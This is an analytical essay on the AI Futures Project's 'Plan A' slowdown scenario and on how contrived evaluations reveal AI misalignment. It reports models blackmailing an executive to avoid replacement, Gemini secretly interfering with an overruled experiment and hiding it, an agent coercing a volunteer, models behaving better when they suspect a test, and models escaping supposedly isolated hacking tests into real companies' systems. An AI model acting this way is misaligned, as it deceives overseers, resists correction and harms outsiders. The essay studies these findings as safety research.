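Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't one of its listed authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices. Everybody else behaves naturally, and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. China therefore needs a reason to sign. The scenario argues that China has much the same worries as America about the speed of change, social disruption and human extinction, and that it is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

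Like any premise about the real world, a decade of good American decisions needs a cause. Alexander says the authors' "excuse" is a set of AI forecasters so trustworthy that voters and politicians follow their advice. These forecasters are another large change to the world, and they can't explain the decision to sign in 2029, because most of them come later in the story.

Alexander gives several reasons why a wise government would not go more slowly still. The most important is that the agreement might collapse, as arms control agreements do. American nuclear arms treaties with Moscow held for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which the authors calculate it could turn into a decisive advantage in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving,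 so somebody might eventually train a dangerous AI on a university's computers.

The Iranian example fits the premise badly. The United States left that deal in 2018, after a change of president, and in Plan A it never does this. If its wisdom were guaranteed for a century, there would be less reason to hurry. By using this example, Alexander plans for a less reliable United States than the one in the story, which makes the advice more useful to the actual United States.

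### Asking what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) explains why the group writes policy as fiction. Its method is to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. At every step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and its own constraints.

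Sometimes the writer finds that a proposal has hardly any content. Someone may propose "democratic, multinational development of AGI" with no idea who would vote on what. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy, such as offering retraining because governments did so when earlier machines replaced workers. In the story, an accountant who has lost her job to an AI retrains as a plumber, and then AI researchers solve robotics and automate plumbing.

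Another common fault is to end the scenario too early. Many people want America to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern asks what America would do next. If China is a year behind, America could use that year to sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Someone who has no answer doesn't yet know what winning the race is for.

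A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a leading company has an AI that makes its research fifty times faster, but the company can't tell whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it hardly affects the choice the company faces. The group accepts that such a law might still be worth having as part of a larger package, or if the main danger is misuse. The disagreement is then about which story of the future is more plausible.

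The equilibrium question is meant to identify plans in which someone ignores their own interests for no apparent reason. Suppose two countries agree to stop training stronger AI. The table shows the value of each outcome to each country, using invented numbers, with country A's value first.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

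If nobody can detect cheating, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a scenario in which both keep the agreement isn't an equilibrium. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and that both countries then race, which is worth 2 to each. Undetected cheating against a partner that keeps the agreement is worth 5, so the expected value of cheating is 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* is above one third. If both countries are already racing, though, neither gains by stopping alone, so inspections that could sustain an agreement aren't enough to start one.

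The group ran into this problem while writing Plan A. The group wanted the United States and China in the story to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. A reliable agreement would be much harder to reach without technology for checking what happens inside data centres, and much of that technology didn't exist. So the group went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed what the group recommends doing now.

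This is the best evidence for the method, although it is the group's own account. A list of recommendations could have included the treaty without anyone asking when the inspectors would need their equipment. Adding the programme made the story consistent, but it didn't make the programme likely to succeed. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years. The commentator Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of the work haven't started or aren't on track.

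The AI Futures Project admits that scenario writing has drawbacks. Readers can't tell which details matter or how sure the writer is of each, because nobody writes a story in which America nationalises AI "with 38% probability". A busy official can take in a list of principles much faster than a scenario. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they didn't think through, and detailed stories tend to seem more probable than they are. The group thinks the biggest risk may be fixating on one story, so it recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected most people to reduce the plan's 90 pages to about five sentences, starting with "We should slow down AI development."

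One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim. If China's leader insulted the American president on television, the two countries' interests would stay the same, but American policy might change completely. The group had partly allowed for this, writing in a footnote that actors do sometimes fail to serve their own interests, but that the writer should then state the reason. In Plan A, America behaves well because the authors decided that it would. They say so openly, but it means that they have applied their test to China and exempted the government they are advising.

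### Would either government agree?

Friedman thinks this is the plan's central fault. A scenario meant to test a policy, he writes, "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". American laboratories are private companies, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. In his view, Plan A gives each country the strengths of both, so that America suddenly commands its industry as China does and China opens itself to auditors as America might.

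The stipulation that the government chooses wisely is used here as an isolating assumption, to see whether the rest of the plan would work. The objection would succeed if the stipulation were a claim about how America will behave, because that would assume what had to be shown. Using it to isolate the rest of the plan is legitimate, but in Musgrave's terms it is only a first step, and somebody has to put the politics back before the plan can guide a real president. Friedman's examples also show that the story assumes more than wisdom, since even a wise president would need 67 senators to approve a treaty.

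A reader of the launch post found a different kind of gap: the story doesn't explain why no candidate wins by promising to take over the AI companies. Voters dislike the companies, candidates compete with ever more dramatic ideas about AI, and the country has taken drastic steps before, such as banning alcohol. Plan B in the appendix comes close, with the president merging the main American laboratories into one project and sabotaging China's. In Plan A, the laboratories stay private. By the group's own test, the scenario should explain why a politician who would gain from seizing them doesn't do so.

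The usual defence of the plan is that what is politically possible can change. Zvi, who doesn't endorse Plan A, recalls that in January 2020 hardly anyone would have believed in the lockdowns and cash payments that followed within months. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, says it is still good to recommend a good course of action to an audience that probably won't listen. These are fair reasons to write the plan down, but they don't show how likely anyone is to use it, since people easily forget the plans that nobody picked up in a crisis.

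China is supposed to agree to Plan A out of self-interest, so critics can question whether it would without challenging the stipulation. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that Plan A assumes China will like it because it fixes everything. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the present course is terrible for China, and that its leaders will probably see this as AI improves and America stays ahead.

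The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* gives reasons to doubt that. America leads in AI by perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. It isn't clear that the gap in AI will last, that eight months would be decisive, or that China, a confident and rising power, would believe it was about to be overtaken for good. One of the scenario's authors conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if it caught up or didn't see the danger in a gap of a few months. But he added that America would then be keener to sign, because the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more.

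That reply helps less than it seems to, because both governments have to want the deal at the same time. Suppose Washington will sign only if it stays at least four months ahead, while Beijing will sign only if it ends up no more than two months behind. No agreement satisfies both, however good the inspectors are. Friedman argues that this is the real situation. To attract China, Plan A offers access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Stipulating that America chooses wisely hides this difficulty, because a wise America accepts those terms anyway.

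If both governments thought that a race would probably kill everyone, Washington might accept a deal that left neither side ahead. Zvi expects something like this because the gains from an agreement would be so large. Friedman had already objected that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

### Which parts are hopes?

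Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to improve the plan, criticised it for "selective optimism". According to Zvi, Ngo's complaint was that readers can't tell which events the authors want people to aim for and which they included for realism. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, places the story about halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The authors have published a supplement that separates the two kinds of event. In their reply to Krier, they say that they wish they had done better but that the format makes the problem hard to avoid.

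The problem is clearest in the Consortium, the body through which the member countries decide what AI research to allow. In the story, it steers research in safer directions and pauses progress at a sensible point. But the scenario assumes wisdom only of America, while China and the others are supposed to follow their incentives, so the Consortium's good judgement needs an argument. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* asks whether that judgement is a forecast or a hope, and finds no procedure that would produce it. When governments disagree about whether a training method is safe, the outcome depends on what most nations think, weighted by their bargaining power. If bargaining fails, each superpower can destroy the other's AI data centres. The essay argues that no government would want to sign without knowing how it could settle disputes without resorting to such attacks.

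The question "What happens next?" was meant to expose this sort of gap. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome something better. He thought that open research and each side's power to retaliate would still be a great improvement on the present race. He may be right, but the plan he was defending is less reassuring than the one in the story, where the Consortium keeps getting the answer right.

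Another participant in the discussion raised a more general problem, which is that any plan to spread power widely has a close variant in which the governments in charge keep the power. Plan A, for example, lets some people use AI without anyone keeping a record of their conversations. Two governments that had agreed on everything else might both gain by dropping that protection. The author answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than one dictator. He had also asked whether the same objection applied to the other plans. It probably does, so it isn't a reason to prefer Plan D, though it is a reason to ask who would lose by removing each protection.

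### When half a plan is worse than none

If a government can't carry out the whole plan, carrying out as much of it as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An economy reaches the best possible outcome only if it meets a set of conditions. If it can't meet one of them, meeting all the others is not, in general, the best remaining option.

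For example, suppose a factory without competitors charges too much and so sells too little, and it also pollutes a river. The best policy would be to bring in competitors and tax the pollution. If the tax is impossible, bringing in competitors may make matters worse, because the factories together will produce more and pollute more.

Plan A's demand that companies publish their research could work in the same way. In the full plan, governments also limit how fast anyone may train stronger AI. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

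| What governments do | Value |
|---|---|
| Require publication and limit training | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |
| Require publication only | 2 |

Publication alone is closer to the full plan than doing nothing is, but it ranks last because dozens of companies learn how the leaders train their models and nothing stops them from joining the race.

Suppose a government attempts the full plan, succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise ends up with publication only. The attempt is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, which is more than the 5 from doing nothing if *p* is above 37.5%. Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If every such failure left publication without limits, and every other case were a full success, the attempt would be worth about 6.2. But if publication alone were worth −1 instead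 of 2, the attempt would be worth about 4.7, and doing nothing would be better.

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that carrying out part of a plan can be worse than carrying out none of it, but not that it usually is. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, believes that Plan A holds up reasonably well under partial or poor implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to get quite far. His co-author Eli Lifland has estimated how some less ambitious plans would turn out, and Hamamoto gives Lifland's median estimates.

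| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| A: international slowdown with verification | 72% |
| C+: American regulation without an international deal | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 25% |

If these figures are right, a smaller slowdown is worth having. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, and the team's estimates do seem unstable. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under an earlier version of Plan A, while the lowest estimate from any author for the 2026 version is 19%. The table also compares plans that governments choose from the start, so it does not cover an international agreement that breaks down in its sixth year.

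The authors describe one plan as worse than no plan if a government carries out only half of it. In Plan B, America sabotages China's AI programme and uses the time it gains to slow down and make its own AI safe. They warn that a government might easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would add an early conflict to all the dangers of the race.

So we have to ask the question separately for each part of Plan A. Publication needs more care than most parts because it is hard to reverse. If the agreement ended in 2036, governments could drop the limits on training the next day, but the algorithms would remain public. Steering progress towards larger data centres reduces this danger, though that also depends on the agreement working until then.

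### A first step that needs a second

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a similar problem within one person's life in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). They ask whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an invitation to review a new book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write an adequate review.

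The values in the publication example also fit this case: 10 if he accepts and writes, 5 if he declines, and 2 if he accepts and doesn't write. Jackson and Pargetter say he should decline, because we should judge an option by what would actually happen if he took it. Their opponents say he should accept, because he is able to write the review and his laziness doesn't excuse him from doing the best thing open to him. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to accept and write, but deny that it follows that he ought to accept.

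In Plan A, the president's signature in 2029 is the step that resembles accepting the invitation. The agreement has to last until 2040, so the presidents elected in 2032 and 2036 must both keep it. Suppose that China always complies and that the values are again 10, 5 and 2. If each later president keeps the agreement with probability 0.8, it survives with probability 0.64, well above the 0.375 needed to make the attempt worthwhile. If each keeps it with probability 0.6, it survives with probability 0.36, and the president should not sign.

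Those who would tell the professor to accept can call his future laziness an excuse, because he could overcome it. But the president of 2029 can't make her successors' decisions, so even those people should tell her to take into account what her successors will probably do. "The United States should sign the agreement and keep it until 2040" can therefore be good advice even when "the president should sign" is bad advice. Plan A makes this easy to miss because it treats three or more administrations as a single wise agent.

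The crash programme for verification is a much safer first step. Inspectors could use the equipment for a smaller agreement, and if there is never any agreement, the loss is mainly money. Friedman, who rejects the grand bargain, also thinks verification research is a sensible investment. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and concessions that each side can take back. An unfinished plan would then do less harm, which matters a great deal when nobody knows who will win the next two elections. But if superintelligence arrives in 2030, small, reversible steps may not add up to much by then.

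### Does anybody need the ideal?

All these calculations compare options that a government might really face, which suggests that the ideal may be unnecessary. Amartya Sen argued this about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Philosophers had worked hard to describe a perfectly just society, and Sen thought such a description was neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between real policies. We can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. We also can't rank options by how closely they resemble the best one. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

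A. John Simmons replied in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010) that this ignores the route. The higher of two lesser peaks may be a dead end, while the lower one lies on the way to the summit. To reach the summit eventually, we have to know where it is before choosing which to climb.

Hamamoto describes a proposal that is a useful test of this question. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and recommended cutting this to about 10%. Suppose the Senate could pass either this limit or tighter controls on chip exports to China, but not both.

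| | Limit on AI research | Tighter export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reduction in the risk of disaster | 6 points | 8 points |
| Chance of a later agreement with China | 20% | 10% |
| Further reduction if there is an agreement | 30 points | 30 points |
| Total expected reduction | 12 points | 11 points |

Export controls look better if we consider only the immediate effects, but the limit looks better once we also consider the route to an agreement. The real probabilities could easily favour export controls after all. If the side that is falling behind wants a deal more, export controls would make China keener to sign and America less keen. But we can't consider this row of the table until somebody has described an agreement worth reaching, as Plan A does.

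Sen could accept this calculation, because it compares two options and requires only that the agreement be better than the present situation, not perfect. Plan A is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", so it is not an ideal in the sense he objected to. According to Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, Plan A also asks critics to judge it against real alternatives rather than a pleasant fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Simmons is right that a choice between first steps can depend on where they lead, but the destination doesn't have to be the best world imaginable.

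A government can also adopt a scenario's goal without following its order of steps. In the scenario, the agreement with China, which is the hardest step, comes before serious regulation in the United States. In August 2026, less than a month after publishing the scenario, the group wrote that in reality it might be good to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement later.

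## What does a test built on an invented situation show about a model?

*AI 2040* starts from a premise that both its writers and its readers know is false. In some AI experiments, researchers give a false premise to the model and try to keep it from detecting that the premise is false. They tell a language model that it handles email for a company, fill its inbox with messages from invented people, and arrange the messages so that the model can hardly reach its goal without harming someone. Then they run the scenario many times and count how often the model does harm.

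The researchers can infer what the model would do for a real company only if it treats the situation as real, or at least acts as it would if the situation were real. Whatever drives its choice must also occur outside the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same two conditions for deciding how much a test result should change our view of the risk.

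A test can meet the first condition and still leave us unsure about the second. Suppose a model does harm in half of all runs of some scenario, and businesses give it 10 million tasks a year. If the same combination of circumstances occurs in one real task in a million, we should expect five harmful acts a year, but if it occurs in one in a thousand, we should expect 5,000. The test measured how often the model does harm in those circumstances, but not how often they occur. Here, that frequency matters far more than whether the model does harm in 40% or 60% of runs.

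### The blackmail study

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025). It grew out of a scenario in the company's documentation for its Claude 4 models, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In that scenario, emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

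For the larger study, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into simulated businesses. The Decoder describes them as email agents that had access to sensitive information and could send messages without human oversight. In the main scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal that the company was about to abandon, and an executive planned to replace the model. According to iAfrica, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets to a rival firm or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved a man's life.

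Anthropic also removed parts of the story to see which ones mattered.

| What the model faced | What happened |
|---|---|
| A threat of replacement, but no conflict over goals | Many models still did harm, often less frequently |
| A conflict over goals, but no threat | Models still did harm |
| Neither | No model blackmailed anyone, and hardly any leaked secrets |

So models didn't resort to blackmail whenever they found an embarrassing email. A threat or a conflict alone was enough to produce harm. This matters for the second condition because either one must be more common in real offices than both together.

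Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* discusses a further version in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The obvious interpretation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the tests understate the danger.

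That may be right, but nobody assigned the runs to the two groups. Each run's group depended on the model's own verdict, much as owning the deception-detection tool depended on how careful a company was in the earlier example. Perhaps in some runs the model reasoned longer, noticed that the emails were too neat, and also thought harder about what exposure would do to the executive. The gap would then appear even if the verdict "this is a test" had no effect on the choice. To find out whether the verdict has an effect, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

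Zvi puts a lot of weight on the same prompts having worked, unchanged, on other companies' models. This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't just a quirk of Claude. But the results from all sixteen models are weaker evidence than sixteen independent confirmations would be, because the models learned from much the same text, including many stories about machines that resist being switched off.

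### Chimpanzees, actors and desserts

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. People were amazed when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers had not worked out how often such a combination would come up by chance. Another chimpanzee, trained by the psychologist Herb Terrace's team, produced a famous sentence of 16 signs that was a string of requests for an orange. When Terrace recorded everything the chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

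Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the evidence is too weak to decide whether AI systems scheme. They point out that the scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so we can't tell whether it would have done the same in a less contrived one. They also complain that many studies have no proper comparison. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver just as much as a model told both to finish its work and to shut down, but only the shutdown case would sound like an attempt to survive.

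The complaint about comparisons is weaker against the blackmail study than against some of the other studies, because Anthropic also ran the scenario without the threat and the conflict. The dessert example also leaves out that only blackmail can hurt anybody, which is why we want an assistant to treat the two cases differently. If it resolves a conflict over blackmail as casually as one over dessert, that is a fault worth knowing about, whatever we call it.

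The complaint that these tests are contrived is much harder to answer, and Anthropic had largely conceded it. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real work usually offers better alternatives. Defenders of such tests reply that they were meant to show what can happen, not how often. As in the traffic paradox, one clear case can refute a general claim, so a single instance of blackmail, however contrived, refutes a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone.

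Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this reply. They point out that a tennis player who once calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, so we need to see whether it keeps happening. This is a fair objection to anecdotes. In the often-repeated story of GPT-4 hiring a worker and lying to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. The objection is weaker when a behaviour occurs in nineteen runs out of twenty.

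They have a better argument when they compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly every night and be gentle at home. On this view, the model was playing a part that the researchers wrote. But a business that deploys an email agent also writes it a part, and its customers have to deal with how the agent plays it. We therefore need to know how closely the two parts resemble each other, which is the second condition again. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards taking drastic action on its own. Researchers could then compare their prompts with the ones that businesses write.

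At least one similar case has already happened outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent, and we can't estimate a rate from one case, but it shows that an agent can try to coerce a person who stands in its way even when no research team has set up the situation.

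### What a search for failures can measure

The 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues describes how researchers find these scenarios by thinking of situations in which a failure would matter, simulating them, reading the transcripts, and revising the scenario until something interesting happens. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project at its own developer. It has objected to an experiment, and the project leader has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Of the other eleven models, only one interfered secretly, and it did so once.

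Twenty runs is a small sample. By a standard calculation, 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and 0 in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. The comparison is also biased, because Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model may have a clean record only because nobody looked for a version of the scenario that it would fail. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against ranking the models.

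Deliberate searching is the right way to find a failure that an opponent might exploit, but it makes the rate useless as an estimate for ordinary work. The scenario also differs from ordinary work because it can look like a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in one. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made no clear difference, unlike in the blackmail study.

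Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, though The Jerusalem Post says that the company still treats the problem as unsolved. A better score on a famous test can mean that the model has improved, or that it has learned to recognise the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. Researchers then suppressed the part of the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and misbehaviour returned in roughly 8% of cases. Unlike the comparison of 55% with 6.5%, this was an experiment, because the researchers changed the model's recognition themselves. However, the change may also have disturbed something else in the model.

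### How well can models recognise a test?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. A similar study in 2025 had found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

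Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test depends a good deal on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 nearly always said that certain transcripts of work tasks came from a test when asked about their origin, but nearly always said that somebody wanted a practical task done when asked about the motive behind them. Both answers are reasonable, because many tests consist of practical tasks. The judgement also depends on which assistant wrote the earlier replies. All the models judged conversations with Claude more realistic than conversations with other assistants, so what looks like recognising a test may partly be recognising an assistant's style.

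Summerfield and colleagues object to describing any of this as a model knowing that it is being tested. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Li and colleagues accept a version of this point and treat their scores as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But they assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

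In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study done at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations. Separately, they searched the reasoning it had written while working for remarks about being in a safety test.

| Type of conversation | Labelled as a test when asked | Remarked on while working |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
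| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| A standard coding test | 100% | 0% |

The gap between the two columns has large consequences. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99.5% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of them but in about 1.9% of its conversations with users, which is 190 times as often. If it recognises only the 26.8% of scheming tests in which it writes that it is being tested, it will misbehave in about 1.5% of tests, which is close to the rate users see. The true recognition rate probably lies between these two figures, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

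To affect a test's result, recognition also has to change what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings fit the Gemini runs better than the blackmail study. For now, we have to measure the effect separately for each model and test, and sometimes even that isn't enough. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

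More realistic details would help, but only up to a point. The test puts pressure on the model by placing an email about an affair in the same inbox as one about the model's replacement, and that coincidence is rare enough to reveal that the situation is a test.

### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of invented situations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The premise is still false, because the new model never spoke to that user, but that is the only difference from what happened. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

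Because the conversations are a fair sample of real use, the rate of misbehaviour in them forecasts the rate after release, and anyone with the data can check that forecast. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

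The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the last model's. The worst error was for a trick in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which they think engineers can fix.

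The reassuring 5.12% also comes from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Li and colleagues found that when one company's model takes over another's conversation, even rewriting the last nine messages does not remove the traces of the first model's style. An outside evaluator who builds tests from public conversations will usually face this problem. Ivanov claims to have made tests for scheming that models can't distinguish from real use, which would be a considerable advance if others confirm it.

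Tests based on ordinary conversations reveal little about rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. And if a new model gets powers that no earlier model had, old conversations can't show what it will do with them. Simulated use can measure how often common faults occur, but somebody still has to invent situations to test new powers and to find faults that ordinary use would take years to reveal.

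### When the isolation was false

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that a premise of their tests of hacking ability had been false. In these tests, a model tries to break into practice systems that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from such an environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

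In the blackmail study, researchers wanted the model to mistake an invented situation for a real one. Here, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three Claude models did the reverse, wrongly assuming that they were still inside a simulation. The researchers had made the same mistake because they thought the systems were isolated.

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. If it behaves better, the true rate of harm is higher than the measured one, which was the tempting conclusion after the blackmail study. But a model may also behave worse because it assumes that nothing in the test has consequences, and then the test overstates the harm it would knowingly do to real people. We can't correct a score for recognition without knowing which effect is stronger. The assumption that nothing has consequences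 can't fully explain these incidents, though. In *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets were real.

The incidents show that models can do serious damage outside a test while acting on a false belief about where they are. Invented tests therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that nothing a model does in a fictional setting can hurt anyone. The incidents don't confirm that a model in use would blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. The Claude models carried out an assigned hacking task against the wrong targets, which is different from turning on an employer, and nobody had threatened to shut them down.

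We also can't calculate from these incidents how often a model goes too far when it has the chance. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but most of those runs presumably gave the model no route to a real system. We would have to divide by the number of runs that did.

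## How can one tell that a scenario has lost contact with the real problem?

Anthropic had records of its hacking test runs, so it could check whether the tests had really been isolated. A scenario about 2035 has no such records. Readers judge it mainly by how plausible it seems, and a writer can make a story seem more plausible by adding details that make it less likely to come true.

### Why details persuade

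Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found this effect in people who make forecasts for a living. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and only 0.14% for the first. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

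Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's 0.14% was too low. But people also judge the more detailed version more likely when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank possible results of the 1981 Wimbledon final, supposing that the champion Bjorn Borg reached it. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

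A detail is especially persuasive when it helps to explain the outcome. In another question, 58% of students judged that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the mistake. Scenario writers who keep asking what happens next, as the AI Futures Project recommends, fill their stories with such causal links. The links help them find gaps in a plan, but also make the finished story more convincing than it should be.

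Stories also tend to make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. A plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps, which is easy to tell as a story, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a plan has 12 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, no single step looks worrying, yet the plan fails 46% of the time.

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied professional observers of world politics. Those with strong theories tended to deny that history could easily have gone another way. Imagining the alternatives in detail made experts more open to them, sometimes too open. In one experiment, experts estimated the probability of a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis at various moments, and the probability of a more violent one. The two probabilities added up to slightly more than 100%. When the experts judged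 six specific kinds of violent ending separately, the total was well over 100%.

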